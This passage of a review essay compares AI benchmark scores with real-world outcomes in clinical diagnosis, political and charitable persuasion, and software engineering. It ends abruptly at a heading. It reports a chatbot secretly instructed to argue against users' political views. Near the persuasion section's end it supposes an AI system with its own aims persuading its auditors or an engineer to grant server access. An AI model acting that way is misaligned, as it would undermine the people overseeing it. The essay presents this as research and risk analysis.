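Every case in the journal's set ends with a diagnosis that someone thought worth publishing. A system that readily suspects rare diseases is therefore penalized little on this set, but in an ordinary clinic it would frighten patients and send them for needless scans. The emergency cases are closer to normal work, and the gap between physicians and the AI was smaller on them. Training on the published cases probably explains little of the system's score, because it did almost as well on the emergency cases, which are less likely to have been public.

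The simulation's biggest simplification is that the gatekeeper answers in place of a patient, from a complete file, accurately and in clinical language. A real patient may forget when the pain started, or not mention bleeding gums because they seem to have nothing to do with weak legs. The simulation also ends at the diagnosis, so it can't measure whether a patient would have got better.

### 1,298 people and ten scenarios

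Bean and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people talk to an AI system themselves. In autumn 2024 they gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose a next step and named the conditions that informed their choice.

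Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies a rate of roughly 45%.

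The gap was much smaller for the choice of next step, which matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, compared with about 43% for people, with or without a model. If everyone had copied the model's answer, accuracy would have risen by about 13 percentage points. Even then, much of the models' near-perfect accuracy in identifying conditions would not have led to better choices of next step.

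### Where the information went missing

The saved conversations show how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they read the full scenario, but only 69% of the time when they talked to a person instead. Only about a third of the final answers after those conversations included a relevant condition. The model that did worst on the full scenarios did best in conversation, although this could be due to chance.

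Some of the loss came from information that participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two other participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The model sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent advice, but a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

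Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have worked almost as well. The novices who answered virology questions with AI also did worse than the AI alone, but better than novices without it.

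Nobody in the study was ill. Someone with a real headache may describe it better, and think harder about the advice, than a participant paid £2.25 to work from a written description. But the control group worked under the same circumstances, so this doesn't explain why participants given AI named fewer relevant conditions.

### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right next step in 57.3%, well above the human results.

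Simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did, and for the next step the two were only weakly related.

One reason is that the same model played every patient. Bean and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right next step either every time or never, whereas real people vary much more. Another likely reason is that language models are good at summarising a page of symptoms and at using everything in a reply, two things people often failed to do. Microsoft's gatekeeper has a similar advantage over a real patient, although it only answers questions and doesn't have to act on advice.

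Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

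Medical expertise isn't always enough to use a model well, though clinicians should find it easier than the public because they know which details matter. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists using AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

Most patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda designed a tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o and checks the officer's notes during the visit, so it doesn't depend on anyone asking it a good question. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can overrule it.

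In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without it, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

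The benefit grew after Penda worked to change its officers' habits. In the first month, officers left many valid red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them, showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and asked those who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel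 of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used AI.

The notes were again better with AI. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

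These raw percentages are slightly worse for AI, but the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in failures to a slight increase.

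### Better notes, similar recoveries

The quality of a diagnosis or treatment plan is a process measure, which covers what clinicians do, while treatment failure is a patient outcome, which is what happens to the patient afterwards. Some process measures predict outcomes well, such as whether a patient with meningitis gets the right antibiotic quickly. In Penda's clinics, the results for process measures and patient outcomes differed widely.

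Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. If that was a 16% reduction, roughly a third of visits without AI had a diagnostic error. By the same calculation, about half of visits without AI had a treatment error. Yet in follow-up calls, which reached 39% of patients, only 4.3% of those treated without AI said they were not feeling better. Among those treated with AI, 3.8% said so, a difference that chance could explain.

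Most of the errors therefore did no harm that patients noticed within days. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. An officer who treats a child's cough correctly but overlooks anaemia in the blood test has made a diagnostic error, but the cough still goes away.

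Ratings of notes can also exaggerate an improvement in care. The physicians in the earlier study saw only the officers' notes, so an officer who had always asked about allergies, and who now also recorded the answer, would get a better rating for the same care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed larger reductions in errors than the physicians' ratings did, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors.

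The later trial also compared some specific decisions, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever and started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. There were no significant differences, although the numbers were small. But spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But officers fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%.

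Process measures still have an important advantage because errors are common. When a third of visits contain an error, a study can detect a modest improvement with a few thousand visits.

### What a rare event and two weeks can show

Treatment failed for only 2% of patients in these clinics, so even a superhuman diagnostician that prevented every failure would have lowered the failure rate by only two percentage points.

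Rare events also require very large trials. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. That takes about 2,300 patients per group by the formula given earlier for the laboratory trial, or about 3,500 after multiplying by 1.5, as the trial did, to allow for patients of the same officer tending to have similar results. With the same allowance, detecting a reduction of one fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, would take about 26,000 per group. Agweyu and colleagues think a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths, which affected 31 of the patients analysed.

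The result is still informative. Halving the odds of failure lies just outside the 95% interval, so a short-term benefit that large is unlikely.

About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and two weeks is long enough to see whether most infections clear up. Many other benefits take much longer to appear. An officer who notices high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, and one who withholds a needless antibiotic may help to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but neither benefit would affect the endpoint.

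The setting may also have hidden some of the benefit. Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, so AI had fewer mistakes to correct than it might have elsewhere. The trial began four days after the earlier study period ended, so some control officers may already have learned from AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had seen such learning during their study, when the share of visits in which an officer's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

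### Reading mammograms in Sweden

AI had a clearer benefit in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, but those with the highest scores went to two. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not produce more false alarms. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload fell 44%, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

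Several problems in the chatbot trials could not arise in the Swedish screening programme. The software received a complete, standard image of every woman, so nobody had to decide what to tell it. Its risk score determined how many radiologists read each image, whether or not they trusted the score. The software's skill at detecting tumours was also close to the purpose of screening, which is to find them. The chest X-ray study shows that a narrow task alone doesn't guarantee success. The Swedish programme gave radiologists another opinion and also changed how the work was organised.

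Finding more tumours does not necessarily save lives. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published percentages imply that for every 74 cancers found at screening and 26 found afterwards in the control group, the AI group had about 95 found at screening and 23 afterwards. AI therefore caught about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about three fewer appeared before the next screening. Without AI, many of the other 18 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and some might never have made the woman ill. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many belong to each group.

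### Would newer models do better with patients?

The chatbot trials used models that are now old. Bean and colleagues tested three from 2024, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o. Nori and colleagues found that, with a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of Microsoft's simulated cases and o3 solved 78.6%. Newer models are better at diagnosis, so the trials could underestimate what AI can now do for patients.

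How much a better model would help depends on what limited the older ones. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so they had much more room to improve in choosing the next step. A newer model might also lose less information in conversation if it asked about missing symptoms, as MAI-DxO does, and gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users or only widen the gap between the two.

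In Penda's clinics, a better model would have started from the same low failure rate and relied on the same officers. Most of GPT-4o's red alerts were already sound. A newer model could have found problems that GPT-4o missed, but officers would still have had to act on them within a few minutes. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it is awkward for officers to follow advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment to the patient. A slower model with higher scores might have been less useful.

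Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. According to DoNews, patients will talk to the system directly, so it will have to work even when they forget or leave out important details.

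## Persuasion experiments, donations and political opinion

A chatbot that gives medical advice depends on the patient to mention the right symptoms, while persuasion mostly requires the other person to keep reading. AI has also beaten human experts at persuasion in live competition, and its advantage held for real donations as well as stated opinions. But when a chatbot argued covertly with people who had come to it for other things, it hardly changed their views.

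### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 paid participants had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, such as raising the state pension age. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with an AI model or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

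The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

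| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

No individual human did better than the AI average either. In the first two experiments, the estimate for the best human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

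The AI models won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

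The chat rules favoured fast writers. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and canvassers are used to talking to people. In speech, where nobody can take in 294 words at once, the AI's lead might shrink or disappear.

### Donations and signatures

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, decided how much of it to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

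The June 2026 version of the paper reports that people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more than the control group (95% interval 11.3 to 23.1), while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more (0.0 to 12.8). The paper's headline figure, that AI was nearly three times as effective, is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. The gap between the two, 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1), is much more certain. AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave larger amounts.

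Signing a real petition with a name and an email address is slightly more demanding than giving up a few pence from a bonus that has just arrived. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a persuasive conversation with AI raised the share of people who completed the petition form by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

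The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. One likely reason is that opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but a persuasion test that measures only opinions is still weak evidence about which system is best at getting people to act.

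### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned these voters to three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was supposed to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction, but one of them, with 632 people, finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

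Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread (95% interval zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations (0.305 to 0.412). Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The covert argument would shift the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

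The open conversation had an effect similar to AI's in the contest against the debaters. It moved people by 0.49 points on the original five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's length, compared with about 13 points out of 100 for AI in the British experiments. AI was about equally persuasive in both countries once people were willingly discussing the subject.

After five weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then put an economics story into every user's daily digest and suggested questions about money on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They had chosen basic income because it touches on everyday worries about jobs and money. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances to raise them, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

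### Why the effects differed tenfold

Secrecy explains little of the difference. In a pilot during the first month, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the same chatbot to defend social media's effects on mental health, and paid users to discuss social media with it. These users' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of users whose chatbot gave a balanced account, so a covert argument can work when people are paying attention to the subject. The open chatbot also persuaded participants, even though they readily recognised that it was trying to.

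Everyone had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive material, so consent doesn't clearly separate the groups either. The topic was also the same. The remaining differences are how many people the argument reached, how long ago they had seen it and how much of it there was.

The study's figures allow a rough division among the three. About half of the covert group ever saw the chatbot argue its assigned side, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068, twice the average for the whole group. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the same estimate was 0.14, so recency may account for another factor of two. The remaining gap, from 0.14 to 0.36, could come from the amount of argument. The chatbot's covert remarks on basic income ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The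 effect of recency is the least certain, because people's own use of the chatbot determined who had a recent opening, and the estimate changes with a longer window.

This fits what Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found about the source of AI's advantage. A model that persuades by supplying many facts can only do so if people read them, and 54 words is about the length of one reply from a debater.

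### From one conversation to an election

Someone outside an AI company who wants to persuade people with a chatbot first has to get them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried this with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing them to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations. Assuming a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they estimated that these conversations would change 57,000 minds, or 0.04% of the audience. Even with the 21-point effect from the later open conversation, the share would be under 0.2%.

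They also estimated that a chatbot could win a supporter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But that comparison assumes that advertisements lose 99% of their measured effect outside a survey and chatbots lose none. The median expert they consulted thought advertisements would keep 14%, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per supporter.

The chatbots in that study were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements when people had to pay attention to both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models are more persuasive than advertisements. But a better argument doesn't bring in more readers. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who also worked on both Hackenburg studies, argues that reach can vary much more than persuasiveness.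 Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

Many of the people reached will later drift back towards their old opinion. In the 2025 study, support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but only about 5 points remained five weeks later. The effect of a human advocate's video faded about as much. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covers experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, reports that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In the social media pilot, the shift of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine, and chance could explain that last figure. If the 21-point shift faded in the same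 proportions, about 12 points would remain after three weeks and 3 after nine. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey but dropped it when the covert effect proved small, so the true figures are unknown.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again. After five to ten months, opinions had moved much of the way back, whether the persuader was human or AI. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier persuasion no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave, though the charity still had the money from the first round. Fading therefore matters less when someone acts right after the conversation, or votes the next day, than when a campaign needs an opinion to last for months.

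Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, but none of these experiments gave an opponent an equal chance to answer. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. If that holds generally, chatbots on both sides might leave voters less sure of their views without helping either campaign much. An experiment during a real campaign, with competing messages, would be a better test. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes one planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections, with AI conversations on WhatsApp.

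A company that runs a popular chatbot is in a stronger position because it already has an audience. A shift of 1 percentage point among its users could decide a close election, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. The company would still have to wait for people to bring up politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If the chatbot raised politics more often, users could detect the campaign more easily, and so could outside auditors who compare a chatbot's answers over time. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, although they did not use it measurably less.

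### A few well-placed people

Reaching people is a much smaller obstacle for someone who needs to persuade only one official to approve a contract, or one engineer to grant access to a server. An AI system that works with a human supervisor may have that person's attention for hours every day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with its own aims could influence the people who audit it. Neither they nor Velez and colleagues tested this kind of persuasion.

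Some of the results suggest that expertise alone would give little protection against AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public who had nothing to lose by changing their answers. An official can ask colleagues, must follow rules and may have to defend the decision later. The human persuaders were also strangers, and an AI system might do worse against an adviser the official already trusts.

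An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to whether a particular person will agree to a particular request. Someone who needs only one person in an organisation to say yes can benefit from a small improvement in the odds. Suppose each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of agreeing to a request, and a more persuasive system raises that to 4%. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees rises from 64% to 87%. The gain could be much smaller if the first employee to receive the request warns the others.

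## Coding tests, accepted code and developers' time

Software is a good field for comparing test scores with real work because open-source projects keep a public record of every change and who approved it. Researchers have measured whether AI-written code passes tests, whether project maintainers would accept it, how much working time AI saves, and how much time developers believe it saves. The results differ widely, even for the same AI model working on the same projects.

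### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from a real bug report or feature request. The model reads it along with the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automated grader runs two kinds of test on the patched code, both hidden from the model. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The others already pass and should still do so unless the patch has broken something they cover. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test.

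OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company made the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems from an older collection, and 500 remained. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview has since averaged 93.9% over five trials, according to *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark and its variants. That leaves about 30 of the 500 tasks unsolved in an average trial.

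It is hard to say how much higher a score could legitimately go, because some tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The hidden tests for one task use a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Another task comes from a change that repaired three bugs, and its tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

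Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Without passing any of them, a model could score at most about 84%, so Claude Mythos Preview's higher score means it passed at least 51 of them in an average trial. It may have guessed some of the missing details, since programmers tend to choose predictable names. It may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description left out. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could recite details of some tasks or their original fixes. The last ten points on this benchmark are weak evidence of programming skill because they may come from guessing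 or memorization.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are drawn from project histories in a similar way. Frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the flaws raise scores. The engineers who reviewed the tasks judged that 9.4% of them have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with such an audit, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks.

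### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Even perfect tests would check only what the code does when it runs. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, also care whether they can read the code and whether someone can modify it in five years. Holistic grading means judging work as a colleague or client would, instead of by automated tests alone.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to review 296 patches that AI models had written for the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

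Maintainers can disagree about good code. To measure this, METR mixed 47 of the original human patches in with the models' patches. The projects had accepted all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

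The correction assumes that an AI patch as good as a human one would also have had a 68% chance of acceptance. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the resulting uncertainty. A standard calculation shows that the true rate for human patches could be between about 55% and 81%. The gap would still be large, shrinking to about 16 points at 55% or growing to about 30 at 81%. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their automated test scores, so maintainers' pickiness about final details does not explain the gap.

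METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that this is sometimes unfair to the models, because flawed tests reject correct work. To check, METR showed maintainers 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. The 31 patches were not a random sample, but allowing for errors at that rate barely changed the results.

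### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, and others that broke something elsewhere in the project. They also rejected patches that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which METR classed as poor code quality. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the older model's patch had failed the tests, the newer model's failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

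Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code matter when judging how useful a model's coding skill is. A patch that leaves the bug in place is useless to everyone. Volunteers who will look after a project for twenty years also need code they can read, but someone who needs a program to run once, for good or ill, can ignore its style. For that person, the test score is a better guide than the maintainers' verdict.

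METR cautions that each model had a single attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked the automated checks that their projects normally run on new code. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because real maintainers would often demand those tests.

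The gap ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn, a machine learning library, to 43 at pytest, a testing tool. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project or that reviewer.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but chance could explain that difference. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were state of the art when released. METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the automated tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the tasks vary too little in length for a precise estimate.

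No maintainers have reviewed the 2026 models' patches in the same way, so there is no maintainers' score to compare with Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9%. METR's patches also came from Epoch AI's older test runs. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a scaffold upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly. METR guesses that the older scaffold lowered the automated and maintainers' scores about equally.

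Designers of newer benchmarks try to build a maintainer's standards into the grader. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for 87 projects. A patch fails outright if it has certain faults that a maintainer would refuse to accept, and it can earn partial credit on other criteria. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of about 17 in METR's sample. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott picked the tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores are weak evidence of what share of ordinary programming these models can do.

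### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Even if a maintainer would accept an AI's patch, AI may not save the maintainer any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI saved time for 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

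Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Most were expected to take no more than two hours. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers couldn't make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

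Across the 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers reported their own working times, but other ways of measuring the outcome also showed a slowdown. In the raw data, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer. The 19% figure is adjusted because, judging by the developers' forecasts, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in that group.

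Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. The share of time with no visible activity on the screen also rose somewhat. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI-written code.

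The developers' expertise was probably part of the reason for the slowdown. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where AI had less to offer, and many felt that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. Inexperience with the tools seems a weaker explanation. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues treat all these explanations as tentative, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

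*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* notes that earlier trials had found AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster. In the trial with the highest figure, programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. None of them had five years' knowledge of the code, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The two results are compatible if AI helps most where the programmer knows least, though the difference in tasks could also explain much of the gap.

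### How code can pass tests and still cost time

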